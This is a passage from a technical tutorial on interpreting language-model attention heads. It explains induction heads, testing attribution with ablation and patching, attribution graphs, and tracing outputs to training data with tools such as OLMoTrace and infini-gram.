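If the model then writes " sat", the same steps make " on" more likely, and so on to the end of the phrase. When the current token has not appeared before, the induction head usually attends to the first token and has no effect on the prediction.

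Lin and Chanin used Head Finder to sort the 192 heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B by induction score and opened one near the top. In one of its examples, the species name "Glenea anticepunctata" appears several times, split into several tokens. At each token, the head attends to the token that came next in an earlier copy of the name. In a plot, the lines therefore go to the token after the match. A developer who expects them to go to the matching token might think the head is off by one.

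Olsson and colleagues define induction heads with a stricter test than HeadVis's induction score. They give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and check that the head both attends to the right token and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be completing a familiar phrase. HeadVis's score uses ordinary text and measures only the attention weights, so it is better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

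It can also miss heads that match something other than identical tokens. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that matches rhymes. The head put one of its largest weights on the line break after "dream" when processing "gleam", a word that had not appeared earlier in the poem.

QK attribution showed why. The main feature at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main feature at the line break represented a new line after an "ee" sound. OV attribution showed that the head did ordinary copying, reading from a line break and making another line break more likely. The rhyme therefore affected only where the head attended. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

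### A head with three behaviours

A head that does one thing on a developer's prompt may do something unrelated on other text. Researchers had previously studied an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. At a line break, it reads from the previous line break. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head's top examples from a whole dataset, they found two more behaviours:

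- It connects the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It connects the two parts of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head reads from "1" when it reaches "776".

The three behaviours accounted for most of the examples and formed separate clusters in the PCA plots of queries, keys and outputs. Testing the head only on line breaks would have produced a correct but badly incomplete label. Removing the head to change how a model wraps lines might also affect how it handles years.

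A behaviour that looks simple can have an unexpected limit. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the attention patterns and QK attributions both suggested that the head treated them all alike. Luger and colleagues put each year into the same sentence and found that the head's weight on "1" was high only for the years 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cutoff, and looking at more examples might never have revealed it. Trying every value takes little work when a behaviour covers a small, well-defined set of inputs.

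Developers can also make the opposite mistake and take a head with one broad job for a specialized one. Another head in the same model seemed to specialize in choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples from the dataset were multiple-choice questions, and its PCA plots showed a single cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head has one broad job, finding earlier content that the model is about to repeat, but they could not describe the job precisely enough to test it on every example.

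Heads with varied patterns also appear in other models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model trained on 72 million attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models, and used to sort each head's patterns into groups. Some heads had only a few groups, while others had many, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. A classifier given only the group of each head's pattern could tell correct code completions from incorrect ones with 55% to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The groups could help a developer choose which heads to inspect, but they do not explain what those heads do.

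### Tokens that carry information from elsewhere

The label on a token shows what the user typed, but the head reads the token's residual stream, which by the middle layers may contain information from many earlier tokens. Induction heads rely on this information: " sat" can match only because its stream contains information about " cat". In other heads, the added information can make a pattern look like nonsense to someone reading only the labels.

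Luger and colleagues found an example in a middle-layer head of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its top tokens were mostly places, but it was hard to see what connected them. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, the head attended to the list item that did not belong. At the word "Europe", for instance, it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

They tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all of them were in one country, when one was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. They call this same-set suppression. The QK circuit produces it by reversing the similarity between countries and their own cities. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity averages 0.17 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Between the head's queries for countries and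 its keys for their cities, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero.

In one example from the dataset that still made no sense, the head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution found a Zambia feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had read from that name and written Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". The later head was therefore connecting Ivory Coast with Zambia, even though the word "a" and its place in the sentence had nothing to do with either country.

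To check this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the text, and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Across the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. These results fit same-set suppression, because the other countries usually left more weight on "a" than Zambia did. But 0.27 is still much lower than 0.87, so something more specific to Ivory Coast probably contributed. Many of the head's other examples do not clearly fit the rule, and Luger and colleagues say they understand only part of what the head does.

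A developer who sees a large weight on an unlikely word can look for the same cause without HeadVis's internal tools. They can first check that word's row in the attention pattern of every head in the earlier layers and list the tokens with the largest weights, excluding the first token, as possible sources of the information. If an SAE is available for the layer, the features active at the word can narrow the list. The developer can then change these tokens one at a time in the prompt and see whether the unexpected weight drops.

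## Testing whether the attended tokens changed the output

A large attention weight shows that a head read from a token, but the model might have given the same output without that token. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much attention weights explain a model's output, and their experiments give developers reason to test an attention pattern before relying on it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

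In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models simpler than today's transformers. Their recurrent networks read a text in both directions, and a single attention layer then set how much each word counted towards the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews as positive or negative and detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries.

If attention explained these predictions, words with large weights should also matter by other measures. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with the effect of deleting each word. In recurrent networks, the rank correlation averaged about 0.3 for film reviews and 0.1 for newsgroup posts, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relationship. Agreement was much closer in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. In the recurrent networks, a word's activation could already contain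 information from the rest of the text, as it can in the middle layers of a transformer.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights in trained models and checked whether the predictions changed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Replacement weights highlighted "was", but the model's score stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few telltale words determined the prediction.

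Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replaced weights, because no trained model had produced them. Searching for new weights separately for each text makes it easy to find some that leave the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. They succeeded on all four datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy.

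But the new weights were usually less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) was 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The new weights also did much worse than the originals on two of the other three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They also found that some tasks are unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's output. A news classifier scored 0.964 with attention and 0.960 with equal weights for every word, so it hardly needed attention.

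The theoretical debate over whether attention explains a model's output remains open, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that the answer depends on the task. It also describes an experiment in which deleting words with large attention weights changed the model's decision less often than deleting words with large gradients. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024), however, argues that the components of attention that affect the output do have a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

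For developers, the most useful result comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Averaging attention weights over all heads gives good estimates of influence for some models and poor ones for others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned how much to rely on each head:

score of token j = Σₕ θₕ × (weight that head h puts on token j)

AT2 sets the coefficients θₕ by running the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, hiding about half of the tokens at random each time and measuring how the probability of the output changes. It needs these 64,000 runs only once per model. On new prompts, it predicted the effect of hiding text about as well as methods that rerun the model dozens of times for every prompt. Attention weights therefore contain evidence about which tokens influenced the output, but researchers had to hide tokens and measure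 the effect to learn which heads to trust.

### Weighting attention by what the head reads

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little, as happens with attention sinks. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes 0.5.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed norm-weighted attention, which measures the length of the whole contribution:

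contribution of token j to token i = ‖Aᵢⱼ WO WV xⱼ‖

Multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector omits the output matrix WO, which has to be included to measure what the head adds to the residual stream. BERT's separator token, one of its attention sinks, contributed little because its vectors tended to be shortest where its attention weights were largest.

The correction also showed that BERT was reducing the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors than rare words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so an ordinary attention plot would not show this effect.

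Norm-weighted attention is only a partial fix because it measures the length of each token's contribution but doesn't measure its direction. Long vectors can cancel each other out, or point in directions that later layers don't use. A developer can instead measure each contribution's direct effect on the logits by taking its dot product with the direction that favours one answer over another, but this misses any effect through later layers. To find out whether the output depended on a token, a developer has to change something and run the model again.

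### Deleting, ablating and patching

Developers can choose from three main interventions, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Intervention | Runs needed | If the output changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace a token | One per change | The output depended on the token, through at least one route | The model ignored the token, or the same information was available elsewhere |
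| Ablate (remove) a head | One per head | The output depended on what the head added | The head had no effect, or other heads made up for its absence |
| Patch an activation from a contrasting prompt | One per location, plus one for each prompt | The location holds information that differs between the prompts, and later layers use it | The location doesn't hold the difference, or matters only together with others |

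The most sensitive measure of the effect of deleting a token is the drop in the log-probability of the original output. If a support bot's answer has a probability of 0.80 with the full prompt and 0.10 with one sentence deleted, the drop is ln(0.80 ÷ 0.10), or about 2.1. Deleting a similar sentence that received little attention gives the developer a baseline. If both deletions have the same effect, the sentence that received more attention did not have more influence on the output.

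Deleting a token can make the text ungrammatical and shifts the position of every later token, which may change the output for unrelated reasons. Replacing a name with another name avoids both problems. With open weights, a developer can also leave the text in place and mask the token so that no attention head can attend to it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do.

When a prompt states the same fact twice, deleting one copy often leaves the output unchanged because the model can use the other. Deleting both would reveal the fact's effect. If the developer doesn't know where the copies are, hiding random groups of sentences can help find them.

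Deleting a token also doesn't test any particular head, because the token's information may have reached the output through another head. To test a single line in an attention plot, a developer can set that one score to minus infinity before softmax. That weight becomes zero, the other weights in the same softmax increase so that they still sum to one, and the prompt stays the same.

Ablating a head removes everything it adds. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common versions. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, a value that later layers may never normally receive. The output could then change because that value is unfamiliar rather than because the model needed the head's information. Mean ablation reduces this risk by replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset. If the two versions give different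 results, a developer should be cautious about the result from zero ablation.

Ablating a head may show no effect because backup heads become active when another head stops working. Redwood Research found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name when the usual heads are missing. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of Claude Haiku 3.5's heads to change one prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

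A developer who gets a null result from ablating a head can use the same method by recording the normal attention patterns, holding the other heads to them, and repeating the ablation. If an effect appears, the model used the head in the original run, even though it could have produced a similar output without it. If there is still no effect, it is less likely that other parts of the model are compensating, but still possible, because freezing the attention patterns doesn't stop the MLPs or value vectors from doing so.

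Activation patching, which the TransformerLens tutorial used on the milk prompts, is more specific because it copies a single activation from one prompt into a run on a contrasting one. The result is usually a fraction:

share restored = (patched − contrasting) ÷ (original − contrasting)

If copying one head's output raised the milk prompts' logit difference from −3.55 to 1.42, compared with 3.55 originally, it would close (1.42 + 3.55) ÷ 7.10, or 70%, of the gap between −3.55 and 3.55.

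The copied values come from real text, so they are less likely than zeros to disrupt the model. The two prompts need matching token positions and should differ only in what the developer wants to study. Patching can't detect anything the two prompts share. For example, both versions of the milk prompt call for a name, so swapping the giver would not reveal which heads make the model predict a name instead of "the".

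A developer can also patch only a head's attention pattern or only its value vectors. If patching the attention pattern restores the answer, it matters which tokens the head attends to. If patching the value vectors restores it, the important difference is in the information at those tokens.

Testing every head at every token of the 17-token milk prompt would take 144 × 17 = 2,448 runs. Developers can use gradients to estimate many of these effects at once, then choose what to patch.

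### Input attribution and integrated gradients

Input attribution methods automate the search for influential tokens. Some repeatedly change the input and rerun the model, typically 10 to 100 times, according to Poché and colleagues. Others use gradients, and the simplest of these multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This can miss an important word when the model is already very confident, because a tiny change to the word then has almost no effect on the output.

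Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For example, let f = x₁ · x₂, with inputs (2, 3) and a baseline of zero. Along the path, x₁ = 2α and x₂ = 3α.

- The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5. The score is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, or 2α, which averages 1. The score is 3 × 1 = 3.

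Integrated gradients scores always add up to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline, which is 6 here. Gradient times input gives scores of 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12, twice the output.

Integrated gradients isn't better for every purpose, however. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so 6 is the correct score for the effect of deleting x₁ alone. Integrated gradients instead divides the credit between the two inputs, which work only together.

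The scores also depend on the baseline, and starting from (1, 1) instead of zero changes them from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in each token's embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. The baseline is often all zeros or the embedding of a padding token. Points along the path do not correspond to real words, so some of the gradients are computed at inputs unlike anything in the training data.

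### Captum, Inseq and Interpreto

Three open-source libraries offer ready-made attribution methods. Captum is a general library for PyTorch models, Inseq is for models that generate text, and Interpreto is for Hugging Face language models. Poché and colleagues, who develop Interpreto, compare them on five points:

| | Captum | Inseq | Interpreto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Yes | No | Yes |
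| Text generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithfulness metrics | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simple interactive view of generated text | No | No | Yes |
| Choice of scoring tokens, words or sentences | No | No | Yes |

The comparison emphasizes Interpreto's strengths. Interpreto probably takes the least work for a standard Hugging Face model, but Captum is the safer choice for a custom PyTorch model.

The same method can give different scores in different libraries because their default settings differ. By default, Interpreto scores whole words, explains logits instead of probabilities, and multiplies gradients by the input. The choice between logits and probabilities matters because a word can make an answer more probable just by lowering the logits of competing answers. For generated text, Interpreto's developers recommend producing the output first and then passing it to the library as the target.

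Interpreto includes two metrics for checking scores. The deletion metric removes words in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the original output after each step. Suppose the probability starts at 0.8 and one method's ranking lowers it to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while another's lowers it to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The average heights of the two curves are about 0.32 and 0.55, and the first ranking is better because its average is lower. The insertion metric starts with the words missing and puts them back in the same order, so a higher curve is better.

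These metrics measure how well a method works on a particular model and set of texts, not how good a library is. In a similar deletion test by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, AT2 consistently beat both a gradient method and average attention. Average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so a method that works well on one model may not work well on another.

In long answers, part of a prompt can also influence the final sentence indirectly, through sentences the model wrote earlier. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, which adds these indirect effects to ordinary attribution scores. On two question-answering datasets, CAGE improved all five methods it was combined with, doing better in all 40 deletion comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Its graphs connect pieces of text, unlike the feature graphs described below.

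A good deletion score shows that a ranking predicts the effect of removing text. It doesn't show how the model used the text, and the unusual inputs that deletion creates can distort the result. Deletion would still expose a method whose scores don't depend on the model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) scores the words in a prompt using a fixed table of word vectors, without running the language model, so its ranking would be the same for every model and every output. In the paper's example, "AI" scores 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018, which looks sensible.

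### Attribution graphs

Input attribution links the prompt to the output but leaves out the steps between them. An attribution graph shows these steps as features, with arrows showing how each feature affects others. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, introduced the method. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes circuit-tracer as the open-source reference implementation. Neuronpedia hosts graphs for selected models, so developers can try the method without setting up the software.

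*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains how to build a graph for one prompt:

1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network related to the SAE. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features.
2. Add an error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The combined model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for this prompt.
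3. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalization steps. The direct effect of one active feature on another is now linear, so a single number can describe it.
4. Calculate these effects for the most influential features (up to 7,500 in this case), then remove weak features and arrows to make the graph readable.

When attention is frozen, the graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicted " Sally", and the graph had a strong arrow from the earlier " Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to it. Kamath and colleagues say this missing information makes the graph useless for many prompts.

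They filled the gap by combining QK attribution with a "head loading" for each arrow, which is the part that each head contributed:

loading of head h = aₛ aₜ (vₜ · WO WV vₛ) × attention weight

Here, aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and target features, and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. A head with a large attention weight has a small loading if it carries little of the source feature into the target.

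For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads with high loadings attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at " Sally" only from the calculation of those heads' attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. This is much stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone, because the intervention changed only the proposed reason for attending.

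In April 2026, Neuronpedia gave developers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the graphs, which use a method from the research group OpenMOSS to replace attention layers with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lorsa consists of thousands of simple heads, each of which writes in a single direction, and only a few are active at once (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). When a developer selects a head in the graph, Neuronpedia lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another.

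Another approach is to train the model to use fewer connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the effects between features, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. These graphs are easier to read, but they explain the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

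### What the graphs leave unexplained

The error terms from step 2 appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect the output but have no interpretation. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node. The completeness score measures how much of each node's input comes from features or tokens instead of errors. It is more lenient because a path that includes an error node still counts in part.

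Both scores depend on the transcoder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. Its new design, which lets some layers use more features than others, scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a version with a fixed number per layer. Developers should check the scores for their own graph, since an average over other prompts may not apply to it.

Pruning a graph to make it readable can also remove much of the behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers tested an earlier kind of feature graph by replacing everything outside it with average values. The graphs small enough for them to interpret scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, where 1 would mean that the graph fully reproduced the model's performance on the task.

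In a graph with frozen attention, even a perfect replacement score doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. Replacing the attention layers can explain more of this but introduces new errors. When Kamath and colleagues tried a transcoder-like replacement for attention, error nodes dominated the results, so they used SAEs on the residual stream instead. With that approach, though, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the graph may describe them accurately only for very small changes.

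Some features in a graph may also be little more than individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise" that largely match neurons already in the MLP. To check an important feature, a developer can turn it down in the original model with attention unfrozen and see whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

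## Finding matching text in the training data

Attention tools and attribution graphs trace an output to the prompt and to parts of the model, but they don't show which documents the model learned from. The least compute-intensive way to look for those documents is to search the training data for the words of the output. The search requires the output and the training text, but no GPU or access to the model's weights.

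### OLMoTrace in five steps

OLMoTrace, the tool behind the Celine Dion matches described earlier, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the weights. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe five steps that turn a response into highlighted phrases and a ranked list of documents:

1. Find every maximal span, which is a stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer one that also does. A span can't start or stop partway through a word, and a full stop or line break can come only at its end.
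2. Keep the most unusual spans, about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to 10 documents for each span, picked at random if more than 10 contain it.
4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlight, and merge extracts from the same document into one entry.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score, using the prompt and response together as the query.

In step 2, the tool multiplies together each token's share of the training data for all the tokens in a span. Five common tokens at 2% each give 0.02⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Three rare tokens at 0.001% each give 10⁻¹⁵, which is smaller, so the tool ranks the shorter but rarer phrase higher. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest spans instead, they retrieved less relevant documents.

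BM25 adds up a score for every query word w that appears in a document:

score = Σ rarity of w × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × length ÷ average length))

Here, f is the number of times w appears in the document, and k and b are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. In a document of average length, a word that appears ten times counts only about 2.2 times as much as it would if it appeared once. In OLMoTrace, BM25 only reorders the documents from step 3, so it can't add a document that has the same content in different words.

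### How a suffix array finds the longest match

Comparing every possible span with trillions of tokens would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine that uses a suffix array. A suffix array lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

Suppose the whole training set is "the dog chased the cat up the tree", with each word as one token. The sorted list has eight entries:

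| Entry | Text from that position to the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | cat up the tree |
| 2 | chased the cat up the tree |
| 3 | dog chased the cat up the tree |
| 4 | the cat up the tree |
| 5 | the dog chased the cat up the tree |
| 6 | the tree |
| 7 | tree |
| 8 | up the tree |

The model then writes "the dog chased the tree". The engine finds that this sentence would go between entries 5 and 6 in the list. Alphabetical order puts texts with the same beginning next to each other, so one of these two neighbours must have the longest match. Entry 5 shares the sentence's first four words and entry 6 shares only the first. The longest match from the first word is "the dog chased the", which the engine found with one query instead of trying "the", "the dog" and so on.

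The engine does the same from every other word of the output, in parallel. The matches from "dog" and "chased" end at the same place as the first match, so they are contained in it and the tool drops them. The match from the second "the" is "the tree", which ends one word later, so the tool keeps it. That leaves two maximal spans, "the dog chased the" and "the tree".

These spans overlap at "the". If both passed the filter in step 2, step 4 would merge them and highlight "the dog chased the tree", a sentence that isn't in the training data. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) confirms that a highlighted phrase may not appear in full in any single document. Before concluding that the model copied a full sentence, developers can open the documents to check that one of them contains it.

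Each step halves the part of the list still to search, so searching eight entries takes three steps and searching trillions takes about 40. Each step reads the disk twice, and Ai2 splits its index into 12 parts, so looking up one token of the response takes 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 disk reads. At 80,000 reads per second, a 100-token response takes about 1.2 seconds.

### Speed and relevance

OLMoTrace searches all the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, which has 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents and includes the examples used to turn the base model into a chat assistant. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use. The steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per response on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 TB of solid-state disks, and the average response had 458 tokens.

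The documents are on topic only some of the time. GPT-4o rated them from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document in each list averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. Of the first documents, 63% scored 2 or 3, which counted as relevant. GPT-4o's ratings of an earlier version of the system mostly agreed with a human expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to choose the final settings, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

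Even a score of 3 measures only how well the topic matches. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output or as a citation that supports it. Estimating influence directly would take too much computation with trillions of tokens, so they chose word-for-word search, assuming that documents sharing the output's wording are likely to have influenced it.

### Public indexes and private data

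OLMoTrace runs in the Ai2 Playground, a free chat site, and covers Ai2's own models. It started in April 2025 with OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE, and according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), it also works with Olmo 3. Ai2's newest fully open models are the five small Olmicro models of November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that they come with their training data, so developers can index it themselves. The smallest was trained on about 620 billion tokens, which would need an index of roughly 4 TB.

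Developers can also query infini-gram directly. Its *API Endpoint* lists indexes of the full training data for the three original OLMoTrace models, but none for Olmo 3. It also lists public collections such as the Pile and C4, which many other models have trained on. The *API Endpoint* for infini-gram mini, a related engine, covers parts of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. These searches can show that a text was available online, but not that a particular company trained on it.

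For its own fine-tuning data, a team can build a private index. infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* gives the requirements:

- The data must be in JSONL files, with one document per line and its text in a field called `text`.
- The index takes about 7 bytes of disk space per token, plus up to 12 bytes per token for temporary files while building it.
- Each part of the index can hold at most 0.4 tokens per byte of memory.

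A fine-tuning set of 50 million tokens would need about 350 MB for the index, 600 MB of temporary space and 125 MB of memory, which any laptop has. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports that indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one large server. The infini-gram *Python Package* runs the searches locally on Linux or macOS, so private data stays on the team's own machines.

The package counts phrases and retrieves documents, but it doesn't highlight matching text in a response as OLMoTrace does. Ai2 has released the core of OLMoTrace as open source. The index supports the GPT-2, Llama 2 and OLMo tokenizers, and a team can add another if its vocabulary has no more than 65,535 tokens. Many newer models have larger vocabularies, but this is rarely a problem because the index doesn't have to use the model's own tokenizer. OLMoTrace, for example, splits OLMo's responses with the Llama 2 tokenizer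 before searching.

A developer should index exactly the text that went into training. Templates, cleaning scripts and deduplication can change that text, and a single different token breaks a match. If the developer fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model, the index leaves out the data that model was trained on before.

### Searching for paraphrases

Suppose a support bot tells customers that they have "a month to send items back", and the fine-tuning data contains the sentence "Our refund window is 30 days." A word-for-word search finds nothing useful because the two share no distinctive phrase. Developers have three ways to widen the search:

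| Search | What it finds | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram with AND | Documents where chosen words or phrases appear near each other | Misses synonyms the developer didn't think of |
| BM25 over the whole training set | Documents that share many words with the output, especially rare ones | Misses paraphrases with few shared words |
| Embedding search | Documents with a similar overall meaning | Returns documents on the right topic that lack the key fact |

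The first option works well for names and dates. A query such as "refund AND 30 days" finds places where the two terms appear within 100 tokens of each other, and the developer can raise the limit to 1,000. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram checks only a sample, so it may return zero for words that do occur together.

Embedding search uses a separate model to turn each document and the output into lists of numbers. It returns the documents whose lists, treated as vectors, point in the directions most similar to the output's. In the refund example, it should find the right document, but it might rank a page about a 14-day refund window just as high. It also has to run the whole training set through a neural network, which is easy for fine-tuning data but takes a lot of computing for trillions of tokens.

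BM25 needs no neural network, and researchers also use it as a baseline for methods that estimate influence.

### DataDignity: finding a source that researchers planted

It is hard to measure how often these searches find the right document, because most facts appear in many places. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, solved this with FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things. They trained nine open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and then asked them questions that only the articles could answer.

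Li and colleagues also made it harder to find the source by matching words or topics. They wrote versions of each article that keep the facts but change the wording or the surrounding context, and they count these as correct sources. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. If a method ranks an anti-document above the real source, it has matched the topic but not the fact.

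They asked each question in plain form and in four altered forms, and measured Recall@10, the percentage of responses with a correct source among the top ten documents. These are the averages over the nine models:

| Form of the question | Best existing search | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscated: unrelated words replace many of the original ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Role-play: a persona or scenario surrounds the question | 42.9 | 62.5 |
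| Noise: unrelated text surrounds the question | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect: the question is roundabout or needs several steps | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The first column of results favors existing methods because it shows the best score among eleven of them for each model and form of question. Nine of the eleven were embedding searches. The other two used MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share, and found the source less than 1% of the time. MinHash compares whole texts, so it finds almost no overlap between a ten-word answer and a long article, even if the article contains every word of the answer. Its low score is therefore little evidence of how well BM25 or infini-gram, which Li and colleagues did not test, would do.

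The trained scorer is a small network that turns a response r and a document D into two lists of numbers and gives the pair a score s, which is higher when the lists point in similar directions. Training minimizes:

loss = −log [exp s(r, D⁺) ÷ (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D⁻))]

D⁺ is a correct source, and the sum covers wrong documents, including anti-documents. The loss is small only if the correct source scores well above all the wrong ones. Li and colleagues trained the scorer with plain questions on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest, so its training data included neither the test articles nor any altered questions.

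The scorer can use text embeddings, the model's own activations or both. Embeddings worked best for plain questions and activations for obfuscated ones. A second method, SteerFuse, combines activations with embedding search and needs no training. It averaged 42.3, but most of its gain came from the embedding search.

A team that wants its own scorer needs thousands of responses with known sources, and few teams have them. Li and colleagues created theirs by adding fictional articles to the training data, and a team could do the same with a test copy of its model. Real data would probably be harder, because several unrelated documents may support the same answer.

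Their results also suggest including the question in the query for ordinary embedding search when the question is plain. For plain questions to Qwen2.5-7B, one embedding model found the source 7.3% of the time from the answer alone and 70.9% with the question added. Many answers were short phrases with too little information to identify an article. For obfuscated questions, adding the question lowered the rate from 59.2% to 18.3% because it put misleading words in the query.

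### What a match shows

A long match on unusual wording shows that the model could have learned the text from that document, but, as with the Celine Dion biography, the model might have written the same words without training on it. The user may also have included the phrase in the prompt, where an induction head could copy it, so a developer should search the prompt before attributing the phrase to the training data.

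Liu describes a useful match. OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August 2023 date in examples from the later chat training, and Ai2 removed statements about cutoff dates from the 32B model's data.

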